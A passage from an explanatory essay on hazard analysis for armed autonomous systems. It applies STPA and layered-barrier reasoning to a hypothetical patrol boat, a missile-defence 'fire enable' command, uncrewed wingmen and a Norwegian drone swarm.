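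Timing is easy to overlook when controls are modelled as a row of barriers. Suppose the patrol boat's gun is about to fire, and a fishing boat will cross the line of fire in 12 seconds. The radar takes 4 seconds to establish the fishing boat's course, and the warning takes 1 second to reach the shore. The operator needs 7 seconds to notice it and press "abort", and the command takes 1 second to travel back. It arrives after 13 seconds, 1 second too late. If the mission software has the authority to withdraw permission to fire itself, it can do so after about 4 seconds. In the Swiss cheese model, the abort command and the software check would each be one slice, but only the software check is fast enough here.

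### Translating a barrier into STPA

To model a barrier in STPA, the analyst asks who or what operates it, what information that person or machine needs, and what could make their action unsafe. Suppose the commander becomes the second approver and must refuse any attack that would kill people the boat may not attack. In the case of the seized fishing boat, the commander would have to know that hostages are aboard. The video cannot show people below deck, so this information must come from elsewhere, such as a harbour report that a crew is missing. If the commander sees only the operator's video, both will probably make the same mistake. The second approval also creates new unsafe control actions, since the commander may refuse a justified attack or take so long to agree that the guarded ship sinks.

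Here are the answers for some of the boat's other protections:

| Protection | Who operates it | What the controller must know | How its action could be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger-zone check | Mission software | The position and course of every vessel the shots could reach | It permits fire with a bystander behind the target, or withholds permission because of a false contact |
| Limit on the patrol area | Headquarters sets it; the software applies it | The boat's true position and the limits now in force | The software applies old limits after a ceasefire |
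| Lock on the gun | The operator | Whether the gun should be able to fire at this stage of the patrol | The operator leaves the gun armed on the way home, or locks it during an attack on a guarded ship |
| Abort | The operator or the commander | What the target is doing now | Each expects the other to send the command |

Some barriers have no operator at sea. For example, a steel stop that keeps the gun from turning towards the boat's own mast works without sensors or decision logic. Its control loop is in the shipyard, where an engineer has to know which parts of the boat the gun could hit. The stop becomes inadequate if someone later bolts a new antenna to the deck and nobody tells that engineer.

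Proposals for weapon safety often leave these questions open. *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety* (2025) recommends fail-safe mechanisms, several layers of human oversight, algorithms for ethical decisions and stronger cybersecurity for autonomous weapons. All of these may be worth having, but human oversight can't protect anyone until someone decides who the human is, what that person can see and how long they have to act.

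### The four layers of the Pacific 24

The Pacific 24 is a small inflatable boat with a rigid hull that the Royal Navy uses for rescues and boarding parties. BAE Systems, which builds it, worked with the Navy on a version that can operate without a crew. The Royal Navy (2020) announced the launch of this version for trials and said a sailor should be able to give the boat a general task and let it decide how to carry out the task.

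The boat appears to have been unarmed. BAE Systems (2019) listed a camera and a long-range loudspeaker for warnings among the equipment on an earlier prototype, but described a weapon system only as "planned", with a human operator making the final decision on engagement and targeting. Five years later, after trials near Portsmouth, the Royal Navy (2024) still wrote that weapons "could be added". The confusion may come from a different BAE boat, the P950 demonstrator. According to Scott's report for the defence publisher Janes, *P950 unmanned testbed set for weapon firings*, that boat carried a heavy machine gun, which the company was preparing to fire on a Scottish range.

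*Defence MASS Technology Update* (Woods and Crabb, 2021), a joint BAE Systems and Royal Navy presentation, describes how the Pacific 24's developers argued that it was safe. The developers wrote a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They laid it out in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and the evidence for each. The main claim was that the boat was acceptably safe to use, and they supported this by arguing that it was as safe as the crewed version. Much of the design had not changed, so they could build on the crewed boat's safety case and its log of known hazards.

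They also used four layers of protection, ranging from components with certified safety ratings to procedures that kept a person involved. Woods and Crabb do not present any of this as an STPA, and they describe the hazard analysis only as using well-established processes. But an analyst can place each layer in a control loop:

| Layer | What it provides | Place in a control loop |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Confidence in the equipment from prior knowledge and gradual testing | How reliably the controllers and equipment carry out commands |
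| System oversight | An alternative or additional view of the situation | Feedback |
| Limitations | Operating procedures and limits | Constraints set by a higher controller |
| Fall-back | Ways to alter or halt activities, or react to problems | Control actions |

The layers depend on one another. Without a fall-back, the crew of the supervising ship could see a collision coming but not prevent it. They can only use the fall-back if oversight shows them that something is wrong, so losing the video could disable both layers at once.

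Woods and Crabb judged the layered controls effective in controlled trials and concluded that real operations would require higher levels of system integrity. This judgement is plausible, but it is the developers' own, and their conference slides give no test results or incident counts. During a trial, organisers can choose the weather, restrict the area and keep people nearby who can stop the boat. In a real operation these protections weaken, and the boat's own equipment and software have to compensate. The 2024 trials were somewhat more realistic, since the boat travelled through Portsmouth Harbour among ferries and private boats, but the Navy could still control it only at short range.

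Equivalence would also be harder to argue for an armed boat. Engineers can check that the hull and engine are unchanged, but to show that the boat is as safe as one with a gunner aboard, they would have to compare its choice of targets with the gunner's, including in situations neither has encountered.

### Who certifies the machine's judgement

The organisations that decide whether anyone may use a weapon belong near the top of its control structure. In the British armed forces, duty holders have this responsibility. They are senior people who personally answer for risks to life. The arrangement followed the Haddon-Cave report of 2009, and *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues) explains how it works in the Royal Navy.

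The system has two halves: equipment must be "safe to operate", and people must "operate safely". The authority responsible for the equipment has to defend a safety case and obtain a certificate. Training authorities have to prepare the people, and commanding officers have to make sure they follow their training. Spayne and colleagues compare the two halves to a car's roadworthiness test and its driver's licence. When the Navy departs from normal safety rules for military gain, commanding officers manage the minor risks that result and refer major ones to more senior duty holders.

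Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use a handgun to show where the division fails. Certificates cover the gun's design and maintenance, while the soldier's training covers when to pull the trigger. If software in the weapon decides when to fire, that judgement becomes part of the equipment. Training authorities know how to teach people but not how to validate the data a model learned from. Equipment authorities cannot assess such a model with their usual software ratings, because its decisions are hard to predict. In a control structure, both would have authority over the weapon but lack the feedback to exercise that authority well, and each might assume the other had checked the software's judgement.

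The researchers propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", for systems with a high degree of autonomy. It would add to the two existing categories, since the weapon would still contain ordinary hardware and people would still maintain it. They divide the work of assurance into layers:

| Layer | What the assessors would do |
|---|---|
| −2: Computation | Check individual computations where practicable |
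| −1: Architecture | Define the architecture and check ordinary hardware and software by established methods |
| 0: Platform | Set the system's boundary and the requirements for operators |
| 1: System of systems | Identify the people and other systems it may interact with |
| 2: Operating environment | Define the environment and send live data back to those who prepare training data |
| 2a: Data | Validate the training data and the simulated training environment |
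| 3: Deployment | Monitor operations and update the assurance work |
| 4: Real-world impact | Assess social, political and economic effects |

These layers are responsibilities of the people who grant accreditation, not devices that physically prevent a shot as a gun lock does. Those people get their feedback mainly from monitoring after deployment. A new system would at first receive only interim accreditation for a particular environment. It could earn full accreditation through extensive use, and they could withdraw accreditation at any time. An STPA analyst would treat "withdraw accreditation" as a control action and ask how it might come too late, for instance because units were slow to report near misses.

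As a rule of thumb, 300 missions without an accident show with 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 100 missions. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free missions. The proposal would also use live data to retrain the system for its environment, and each retraining changes the software whose record the assessors are relying on.

Spayne and colleagues based their preliminary conclusions on existing literature and 20 interviews with people from the Ministry of Defence and industry, most of whom confused automated systems with autonomous ones. They were still validating the assurance model when they published it. They expect that some systems will never qualify, and they think buying systems intended to be autonomous is generally unviable for now. The interviews are good evidence of a gap in the current arrangements, but nobody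 has yet shown that the third category would prevent accidents.

In *Towards safer skies*, Jackson, Salmon and Read (2026) applied STAMP to an even larger organisation, Australia's national safety system for remotely piloted aircraft. They drew the control structure they thought safe operations would need, had experts review it, and compared it with the existing system. They found gaps at every level and proposed new feedback and control actions to fill them, notably a national drone strategy. The study covers drones in general rather than armed ones. It shows that a control structure can reveal missing links between organisations as well as between machines, although the gaps it identifies depend on the researchers' view of an adequate system.

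### American precepts for uncrewed systems

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains 36 general precepts: nine for managing a programme, twelve for operating a system and fifteen for designing one. Many resemble the safety constraints an STPA would produce. For example, operators should load and energise weapons as late as possible, and designers should minimise single-point and common-cause failures that could create serious risks.

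The precepts are recommendations. A programme can depart from them if its engineers document their reasons and the official responsible for accepting the risk approves. Two of the precepts on human control also leave a good deal of room for interpretation:

- A weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set or verified in advance. The guide defines a control entity as either a person or software, so the second option lets software give the final consent.
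- Autonomous functions should select and engage only targets that an authorised human has "predefined". That could mean one particular vessel or every vessel that matches a description.

A human decision made hours or days before the shot could therefore satisfy either precept. The weapon's sensors would then have to determine whether the conditions still hold, as with the attack drone's preloaded instructions.

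The guide also recommends an abort function that puts the system into a safe state. It defines a safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment, so "weapons armed" is unsafe in a depot but safe during an engagement, "except to the enemy". Under this definition, locking the gun may be the wrong response during an attack on a guarded ship. But the guide's five example mishaps, which include firing by accident, firing on unintended targets and hitting the system itself, don't clearly cover a failure to defend someone. An analyst who started from that list alone could miss the patrol boat's third hazard, which is that it leaves a guarded ship exposed.

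The Department of Defense suggests "deterministic checkpoints" for software whose behaviour is hard to predict. At each checkpoint, a person or a simpler program reviews the system's planned actions and can approve them or intervene. Monitors that check the software while it runs are one example. A checkpoint is a control loop like any other, so the reviewer needs some information from a source other than the software under review.

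### Keeping nuclear weapons from detonating by accident

Leveson's essay on nuclear weapons describes perhaps the most demanding use of layered protection. Designers relied on three measures to prevent an accidental detonation:

- Isolation keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon.
- Incompatibility means that the weapon responds only to a signal that ordinary electrical faults are very unlikely to imitate.
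- Inoperability means that the weapon stops being able to detonate in conditions such as a fire.

Inoperability deals with a danger that the other two measures share. A fire hot enough to destroy the insulation might defeat the isolation, so designers can include an essential component that fails at a lower temperature and disables the weapon before the fire gets through.

Leveson attributes the record of no inadvertent detonations largely to such simple mechanical measures and to the absence of software from these functions. The essay mentions accidents at Thule in Greenland and Palomares in Spain, neither of which caused an inadvertent detonation. Because there have been few such accidents, it is unclear how much of the record is due to good design rather than luck.

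Leveson recommends that future nuclear command systems use simple hardware instead of software where possible. She would prohibit AI in these systems because engineers cannot provide adequate assurance that it is trustworthy. She also accepts that it will eventually be impossible to keep software out of critical functions.

Some of this advice applies to armed autonomous systems. The lock on the patrol boat's gun can be a simple mechanical device with its own wiring that the mission software cannot open. But a lock prevents every shot, whatever the target. Once the operator has armed the gun, the boat still has to distinguish an attacker from a ferry, and no simple mechanism can do that.

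### When layers fail together

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon has four layers of protection against firing at the wrong target, and each layer fails on 1 in 10 missions where it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail on the same mission is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that some shared cause, such as jamming, defeats all four layers once in every 200 missions. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, describes this situation for two barriers by adding a common-cause term to the probability that both fail independently. With four layers the calculation is:

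P = q + (1 − q)p⁴

Here q is the chance of the shared cause, and p is the chance that a layer fails for some other reason. With q = 0.005 and p = 0.1, P is about 0.0051, or 1 in 196. That is about 51 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of P.

| Design | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four layers with the shared cause | 1 in 196 |
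| A fifth layer that the shared cause also defeats | 1 in 200 |
| Four layers, with the shared cause half as frequent | 1 in 385 |
| A fifth layer that the shared cause cannot affect | 1 in 1,961 |

Adding another layer of the same kind makes the system almost no safer. Improving the existing layers doesn't help much either, since even if all four never failed independently, the shared cause would disable them together once in 200 missions. Adding a fifth layer that the shared cause cannot affect makes the system ten times safer, even though that layer fails as often as each of the others. The collider paper suggests several ways to make two protections less vulnerable to the same cause, including measuring different physical quantities and using different signal paths and power sources.

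Testing the layers one at a time would probably not reveal the problem. With the shared cause, each layer fails in 10.45 percent of missions instead of 10 percent, and engineers would need tens of thousands of trials to detect the difference reliably. In 1,000 tests of all four layers together, however, engineers should see about five in which every layer fails, whereas independent layers would most likely produce none.

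Hopkins acknowledges that barriers are often not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail, but does not consider this a fault of the Swiss cheese model. That is fair, since analysts can consider shared causes when using the model, though they still need some way to find them.

### Finding what the layers share

A control structure helps because it shows where each controller gets its information. The analyst can trace every feedback arrow back to its source and list which protections rely on it. Here is a simplified version for the patrol boat:

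| Protection | Radar | Satellite navigation | Video | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger-zone check | Yes | No | No | No |
| Patrol-area check | No | Yes | No | No |
| Operator's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abort | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The columns show what the protections have in common. An enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals could make the boat appear to be inside its permitted area when it is several kilometres outside. The software's patrol-area check would pass, and the operator would see the same false position on the screen and approve the target. If the designers add a second source, such as radar bearings to the coast, either controller could notice the discrepancy. If jamming of the radio link starts after the operator has approved a target, the approval remains in force but nobody can send an abort. Shared dependence also contributed to an American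 Patriot battery's shootdown of a British Tornado aircraft in 2003.

Shared assumptions are harder to find because the control structure has no arrows for them. On the seized fishing boat, the danger-zone check looks for people around the target, the operator looks for signs of hostility, and the commander reviews the operator's reasons. All three rely on the assumption that everyone aboard a hostile vessel is hostile. If there are hostages below deck, every layer fails, however reliable the sensors are. Analysts can find such assumptions through loss scenarios if they also ask, for each wrong process model, whether any other controller would have a correct one.

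Control structures also leave out some physical connections. Leveson and Thomas warn that the diagrams do not typically show how close components are to one another or how a fire might spread. Two radio links may look independent on the diagram even though their cables run through the same hatch.

The handbook's aircraft battery example shows how much this can matter. The manufacturer had calculated that the battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system, so its valves could not move and smoke stayed in the aircraft. A diagram that showed only commands and feedback would not have included that power supply. STPA analysts usually add sensors and actuators when they write loss scenarios, and they should then ask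 what powers each one.

### Why STPA gives no probabilities

The numbers for the four layers are invented because STPA does not produce any. An analyst can use STPA to find that jamming defeats both the operator's approval and the abort command, but not to estimate that this will happen once in 200 missions. STPA leaves out such probabilities because Leveson objects to treating software and people as if they failed at random.

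Multiplying the layers' average failure rates can understate the chance that they all fail together, even when each average is correct. Suppose conditions are bad on one mission in 20, because of fog or jamming, and each of the four layers then fails half the time. On the other missions each layer fails about once in 13. Within each type of mission, the layers fail independently. Averaged over all missions, every layer still fails once in 10, and no single cause defeats all four with certainty. But the chance that all four fail together is about 1 in 316, more than 30 times the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the averages. For a weapon, the enemy also partly controls the proportion of bad missions, and will jam the link more often after learning that jamming works.

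People who approve a weapon still need to judge whether its protections are sufficient, and they can't do that from a list of scenarios without frequencies. Engineers can reasonably estimate how often a power supply or a motor will fail, because such parts wear out fairly regularly, but they have no comparable basis for estimating how often an enemy will jam the radio link. The designers could instead require the boat to lock its gun whenever the link drops, but then an enemy could disarm the boat by jamming the link, leaving the guarded ship undefended.

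## Analyses done before use: missile defence and teams of uncrewed aircraft

Officials who approve a weapon accept its remaining risk, usually without knowing how often its protections will fail together. The US Missile Defense Agency faced that decision in the mid-2000s, when it was joining satellites, radars, ships and interceptor missiles into a single Ballistic Missile Defense System. The agency based its safety assessment on STPA. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the assessors worked.

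### Assessing missile defence late in its development

Each part of the network already had its own safety programme, so the assessors looked for dangers that came from connecting the parts, such as an old early-warning radar being used for a job its designers had not planned for. They started late, when much of the equipment already existed and engineers had little freedom left to change the design. The equipment's documents could also be ambiguous or out of date. "Non-advocate" means the assessment was supposed to be independent of the people building the system, although Pereira was the system's safety officer at the agency. Lee and Howard worked for an outside firm, Safeware Engineering.

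The late start changed the first steps of the method. The assessors reviewed the hazards that engineers had already logged, rather than drawing up a list of losses, and checked that each hazard had a safety constraint. They drew the control structure from interface specifications and user manuals, leaving out message format details so that the commands and feedback stood out.

The analysts then worked through the diagram with worksheets. For every pair of components, a worksheet had a blank for missing commands, along with blanks for an early version of the four types of unsafe control action for each existing command. In the first pass, the analysts recorded only the possible effect of each problem. In a second pass, they searched the requirements, design documents and test records to find out whether the problem could occur, and whether engineers had required a protection, built it and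 checked that it worked. Where they found a weakness, they recommended a design change, a different test or maintenance procedure, or a workaround for operators.

Managers used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan remedies for the others. Pereira and colleagues call the analysis a "sound basis" for those decisions, but they are judging their own work and give no example of a risk that managers accepted or refused. The system specification in the paper's worked example requires an inadvertent launch to be "improbable", but the worksheets couldn't show whether it was, because STPA gives no probabilities.

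### The "fire enable" command

The paper's example is a fictional missile interceptor that resembles parts of the real one and destroys incoming missiles by colliding with them. The hazard is that the system launches an interceptor inadvertently. The paper contains no findings about the real system.

A normal engagement starts with a warning from the early-warning system. The fire control computer directs a radar to track the target, and once there is enough data to plan an intercept, the operators order the system to engage. The fire control computer sends instructions, called interceptor tasking, to a launch station. The launch station loads them into the interceptor's flight computer, which ignites the rocket motor.

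Before any of this can lead to a launch, the fire control computer has to send the launch station a command called "fire enable". Until it arrives, the launch station discards any tasking it receives and returns an error. The completed worksheet for this command comes to the following:

| How "fire enable" goes wrong | What the launch station does | Contributes to an inadvertent launch? |
|---|---|---|
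| Missing | Keeps discarding tasking | No |
| Given incorrectly | Starts accepting tasking | Yes, together with another wrong command |
| Too early | Accepts tasking sooner than it should | Yes, and the risk depends partly on how early |
| Too late | Delays the launch | No |
| Out of order with "fire disable" | May stay able to launch | Yes |
| Stopped too soon | Not applicable, since this is a single command | Not applicable |

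Pereira and colleagues describe a missing command as a potential "mission assurance concern". This description follows from the hazard they chose. As with the patrol boat, adding a hazard for failing to stop an attack would make the cases in the first and fourth rows dangerous too.

### Two routes with no broken part

The second pass looked at how the fire control computer could send "fire enable" when it shouldn't. According to the specification, the computer sends the command when an operator has entered "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track, meaning a radar record of an object that it still treats as current. The track requirement protects against an operator entering "weapons free" by accident. On a quiet day, there should be no active track, so nothing should happen.

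The specification did not make clear when a track stopped being active, so the assessors interviewed the developers and learned that operators chose the criteria. The software could drop a track after a period without radar input, after the predicted time of impact, after a confirmed intercept, or on any combination of these. Apparently nobody had properly considered what would happen if an operator deselected all three. In that case, no track would ever become inactive. Once the radar had followed its first object, the second condition would be permanently true, and a single mistaken "weapons free" would immediately send "fire enable" even with no threat in the sky.

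The other route begins with a periodic test, in which crews connect the launch station to a simulator that imitates an interceptor. An earlier hazard analysis had found that commands meant for a test could reach live missiles, so the launch station reports whether it is connected only to simulators or to any real interceptor. When that status changes, the fire control computer warns the operator and offers to switch to the matching mode. But the report takes a moment to arrive, and until it does, the computer's process model still shows a simulator. The computer can therefore send a test "fire enable" to a launch station that now controls a live interceptor.

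The earlier safeguard therefore only reduced the danger it was meant to remove. One way to remove the remaining danger would be to label test commands and have the launch station reject them whenever a live interceptor is connected. The launch station already has this connection information, so it would not have to wait for a message to reach another computer.

Neither route launches a missile on its own, because the launch station still needs interceptor tasking. Pereira and colleagues stress that no component failed in either case and that everything operated as intended. This is true of the equipment, but the first route needs an operator to enter "weapons free" by mistake, which the Department of Defense's broad definition of failure would include. However, that mistake is dangerous only because of how the software handles tracks, and replacing or strengthening a part would not have fixed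 that.

### When the analysis is complete

Pereira and colleagues say their hazard assessment is complete once the analysts have examined every control action. This is a firmer stopping point than in a fault tree, where an analyst can nearly always break an event down further and usually stops when experience suggests that the detail is sufficient. Leveson and Thomas make the related claim that an analysis covering software and operators includes all the potential causes of a loss.

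The rule makes the work easier to manage. If a diagram has 50 commands and each needs four entries, the analysts have 200 entries to complete and can see how many are left. But those entries cover only what is in the diagram. Filling in the worksheets can help an analyst notice a missing command between two components, but not a missing component. For example, if a maintenance crew swaps the simulator for a live interceptor during a test, but the diagram omits the crew, the worksheets have no entry for the crew making the swap at the wrong time.

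A finished worksheet can also leave out causes. The assessors found the problem with tracks because they asked the developers what "active" meant. An analyst who had not asked could have filled in the same entries for the same command and missed the problem.

Other hazards lie in the physical connections that control diagrams tend to leave out. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007) applied a different method to the same missile defence system. Its classification includes proximity hazards and resource hazards as well as hazards at the interfaces between systems. For example, radars too close together might interfere with each other, and launchers might share a power supply. The paper's technique concentrates on interfaces, so it would not necessarily find these hazards either.

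The assessors also considered the commands one at a time. In the "fire enable" worksheet, they noted that the command becomes dangerous in combination with wrong interceptor tasking, and they cross-referenced the tasking worksheet. A cross-reference may be enough for two commands, but the combinations are harder to track when several people and machines can give the same commands, as in a team of aircraft.

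### An uncrewed wingman

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has been hoping to develop an uncrewed aircraft that can act as a wingman, the aircraft that accompanies and supports a leader. *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019), a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, applied STPA to this idea. The wingman would take over a role traditionally filled by fighter pilots, and one attraction is that it would keep personnel out of an enemy's firing range. It was a concept, so no aircraft released a weapon as part of the work. In its control structure, software that can make its own decisions has to work alongside a human pilot.

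Robertson considered security as well as safety. The Air Force moves large amounts of classified data across several networks, and an enemy who obtained a wingman's imagery or communications could make the mission fail and prepare a counterattack. A control diagram does not easily capture this kind of loss, because the feedback can work correctly, with the right pilot receiving an accurate picture at the right time, while an enemy receives the same picture. An analyst can include the problem by treating "transmit imagery" as a control action and asking when giving it would be unsafe, for instance when the link is not secure. Withholding it could also be unsafe if the pilot needs the picture to avoid attacking friendly forces.

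Other analysts have also studied teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier studies of such teams, each of which divided a mission into eight phases. The first did not specify the type of mission, and the second considered reconnaissance and air-to-air combat. Phases are useful for analysing weapons because whether it is safe to arm a weapon depends on the stage of the mission.

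### One operator and several aircraft

Some uncrewed aircraft fly as wingmen near a pilot, while others fly in groups supervised by one person on the ground. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) cites early studies in which an operator could directly control only four or five vehicles but could supervise about 12. A supervisor leaves the flying to software and approves or rejects its plans.

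The US Army funded the analysis, which deals with an abstract system rather than a particular aircraft. Its control structure has three controllers:

- The operator states the purpose of the mission and approves or denies each plan, which the researchers call a course of action.
- The fleet controller, a piece of software, proposes plans and turns the approved ones into tasks for each aircraft.
- The flight controller on each aircraft carries out the tasks by controlling its flight, propulsion and mission equipment.

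The losses are mission failure, death or permanent disabling injury, and equipment damage. The example hazards are an aircraft failing to complete its tasks, suffering structural damage, or flying too close to or too far from others. None of these hazards concerns a weapon, and the diagram has no separate command to fire. The full analysis, in Johnson's *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems*, produced 130 loss scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

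Johnson and colleagues describe several ways an operator could approve a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission. A plan might not be urgent when the software proposes it but become urgent as conditions change, without the system alerting the operator. Or the fleet controller might revise its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next appears. If checking takes 30 seconds and a new plan arrives every 20 seconds, an operator who approves only fully checked, current plans will never approve one.

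A plan can also go out of date after the operator approves it. The system might allow approval long in advance, interference might delay the order, or the operator might have no way to change a plan after approving it. The software might also not be designed to detect when changed circumstances have made the plan invalid. This last scenario resembles the one in which the patrol boat fires on a crew that surrendered after the operator approved the target.

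Solving one of these problems can worsen another. Frequent revisions keep a plan current but overload the operator. Freezing the plan while the operator reads it gives enough time for a proper check, but conditions keep changing in the meantime. Johnson and colleagues recommend that the system alert the operator when a task becomes urgent and never replan so often that the operator cannot respond. They leave open which controller should ensure that an approved plan is still appropriate, and when an operator should be able to approve one in advance.

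Somebody would have to answer those questions before armed aircraft were used. A single plan might include attacks by several aircraft, so pressing "approve" once could authorise all of them. The designers would have to decide whether that approval still covers the third attack after the first has scattered the people nearby. An analyst could adapt the study by giving each attack its own approval in the diagram and adding a hazard for harm to people the aircraft are not allowed to attack.

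Johnson and colleagues also argue that simulations are not enough to find such problems early, because a simulation reveals only what its designers set out to test. Their own analysis has a similar limit, but adding an arrow to a diagram takes much less work than building another simulation, and at this stage the system's designers can still change who approves what.

### When controllers share authority

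In the examples so far, an analyst could examine one controller's command at a time, but teams do not divide work so neatly. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) identifies nine ways in which controllers collaborate. Controllers can coordinate with others at the same level, keep their process models in agreement, help complete each other's control loops, share authority over a command, and hand authority over. During a mission, the team's authority, ranking, membership and communication links can also change.

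In a sample of 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, ranging from formation flying to drone swarms, systems still in development used more complex forms of collaboration than systems already in service. The sample does not represent all systems, but a trend toward more complex collaboration is plausible because designers are trying to give machines some of the flexibility of human teams.

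*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents STPA-Teaming, an extension of STPA for this purpose. The analyst first draws the controllers as a team acting on a shared process. Each controller's process model has to include its teammates as well as the shared process, because a pilot who misjudges what a wingman is doing can make a dangerous choice even with a perfect view of the target.

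The analyst then looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. In a team of two controllers with the same two commands, each controller can give neither command, only the first, only the second, or both. The team therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In general, n controllers that can each give the same m commands have 2ⁿᵐ combinations, so three controllers with four commands have 4,096. For each combination, the analyst asks in what context it would lead to a hazard.

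An invented example makes the procedure easier to follow. A pilot and the software of an uncrewed wingman are attacking a vehicle with laser-guided bombs. Such a bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that someone has to keep on the target until it hits. Both controllers can mark the target with a laser, and both can release a bomb. The attack calls for one bomb and one laser. The 16 combinations fall into five groups:

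| What the team does | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a bomb, but nobody marks the target | 3 | The bomb has nothing to steer towards |
| One releases a bomb and both mark the target | 2 | The bomb may follow the wrong spot if the lasers point at different places |
| Both release bombs and at least one marks the target | 3 | The second bomb endangers more people nearby |
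| One releases a bomb and one marks the target | 4 | Acceptable if the timing is right and both mean the same target |
| Nobody releases a bomb | 4 | No bomb goes astray, but the attack does not happen |

Kopeikin's procedure is used to find four kinds of problem with authority. The first row of the table shows a gap, because no one does a task that the team needs. The next two rows show overlaps, in which both controllers do something that only one should do. The fourth row appears acceptable, but a mismatch could occur there if the pilot chose which vehicle to mark, the wingman chose when to release, and the two had different target vehicles.

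Transfers depend on timing, so the analyst makes another list that pairs the start or end of one controller's command with the start or end of the other's. For two controllers and two commands, Kopeikin and colleagues show eight such pairs. In the bombing example, the pilot might stop marking the target before the wingman starts. If a bomb is already falling, even a brief gap could send it off target. If the wingman starts before the pilot stops, the short overlap may be much safer, as long as both lasers are on the same vehicle.

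Writing out thousands of combinations by hand would be impractical, so Kopeikin uses an algorithm that reduces their number through abstraction and automates part of the search. The table above roughly illustrates the abstraction. Counting how many controllers give each command, while ignoring which ones, reduces 16 cases to five. An analyst can return to the individual cases when it matters who acts, for example because the wingman's laser might be less steady than the pilot's.

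In the last stage, the analyst asks why the team might produce an unsafe combination. The analyst first considers how each controller could have chosen its part in the combination, then factors inside that controller, the nine forms of collaboration, and finally other causes such as faulty feedback. In the bombing example, the pilot might stop marking the target because the wingman has acknowledged the handover, when the acknowledgement confirmed only that the wingman's software had received the message. Each controller's process model then shows the other as responsible for the laser.

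Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that an earlier hazard analysis had covered. The search for problems in how controllers work together revealed causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. This is some evidence that the additional prompts help. It would be stronger if two groups had analysed the system separately with equal time, because a second analyst usually finds something new, particularly with a specialised checklist. The case was also a design study, so nobody could check the new factors against events in flight.

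An ordinary STPA can express the same dangers. An analyst could write "the wingman releases a bomb when nobody is marking the target" as a single unsafe control action, with the pilot's behaviour as part of the context, but would have to think of the case first. The list of combinations includes it automatically, provided that both commands are in the diagram.

### Coordination is more than communication

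STPA-Coordination, which Kip Johnson developed in a 2017 MIT dissertation, addresses a similar problem. The analyst uses nine elements of coordination as prompts, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding, and considers how a weakness in each could lead to unsafe commands. Kopeikin's approach generates combinations of commands and then looks for causes, whereas an analyst using STPA-Coordination examines more directly the conditions that decision-makers need to work together.

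Pennington's thesis, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (2024), applies STPA to a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that would fly with human pilots on missions to gain control of the air. The mission involves air combat, but the aircraft was a design concept and released no weapons. The control structure includes both human and autonomous wingmen as decision-makers. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations.

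In a related presentation, *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) emphasise that coordination differs from communication. Two aircraft might exchange every sensor reading without delay and still both attack the nearer of two enemies, because each applies the same rule and neither has the authority to assign targets. A faster data link would not help, and the designers would need to decide who assigns the targets or give both aircraft a rule that reliably makes them choose different ones.

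The presentation also gives a rare figure for the time such an analysis takes. Pennington and colleagues recorded 54 hours to model the wingman case in SysML, a language engineers use to describe systems in linked diagrams. The links let an engineer who changes a command trace which scenarios depend on it. The team noted that the later steps needed more creativity and knowledge of the system, so the software seems to have helped more with keeping records than with finding hazards. The figure does not cover an aircraft with a complete design, classified equipment and several contractors.

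Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) later published the work in the journal *Safety Science* as *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*. Norwegian researchers then drew on it to study people flying actual drones.

### Training operators for a drone swarm

Valkyrie is a swarm of small drones that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has tried out in military exercises. Its three types of aircraft can avoid collisions, land precisely and carry out surveillance on their own. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) also lists searches without communications and "digitally assisted fire support" among the tasks in those exercises. It does not describe any weapon aboard the drones, but fire support still connects the swarm to weapons because information from a drone can influence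 where somebody else shoots.

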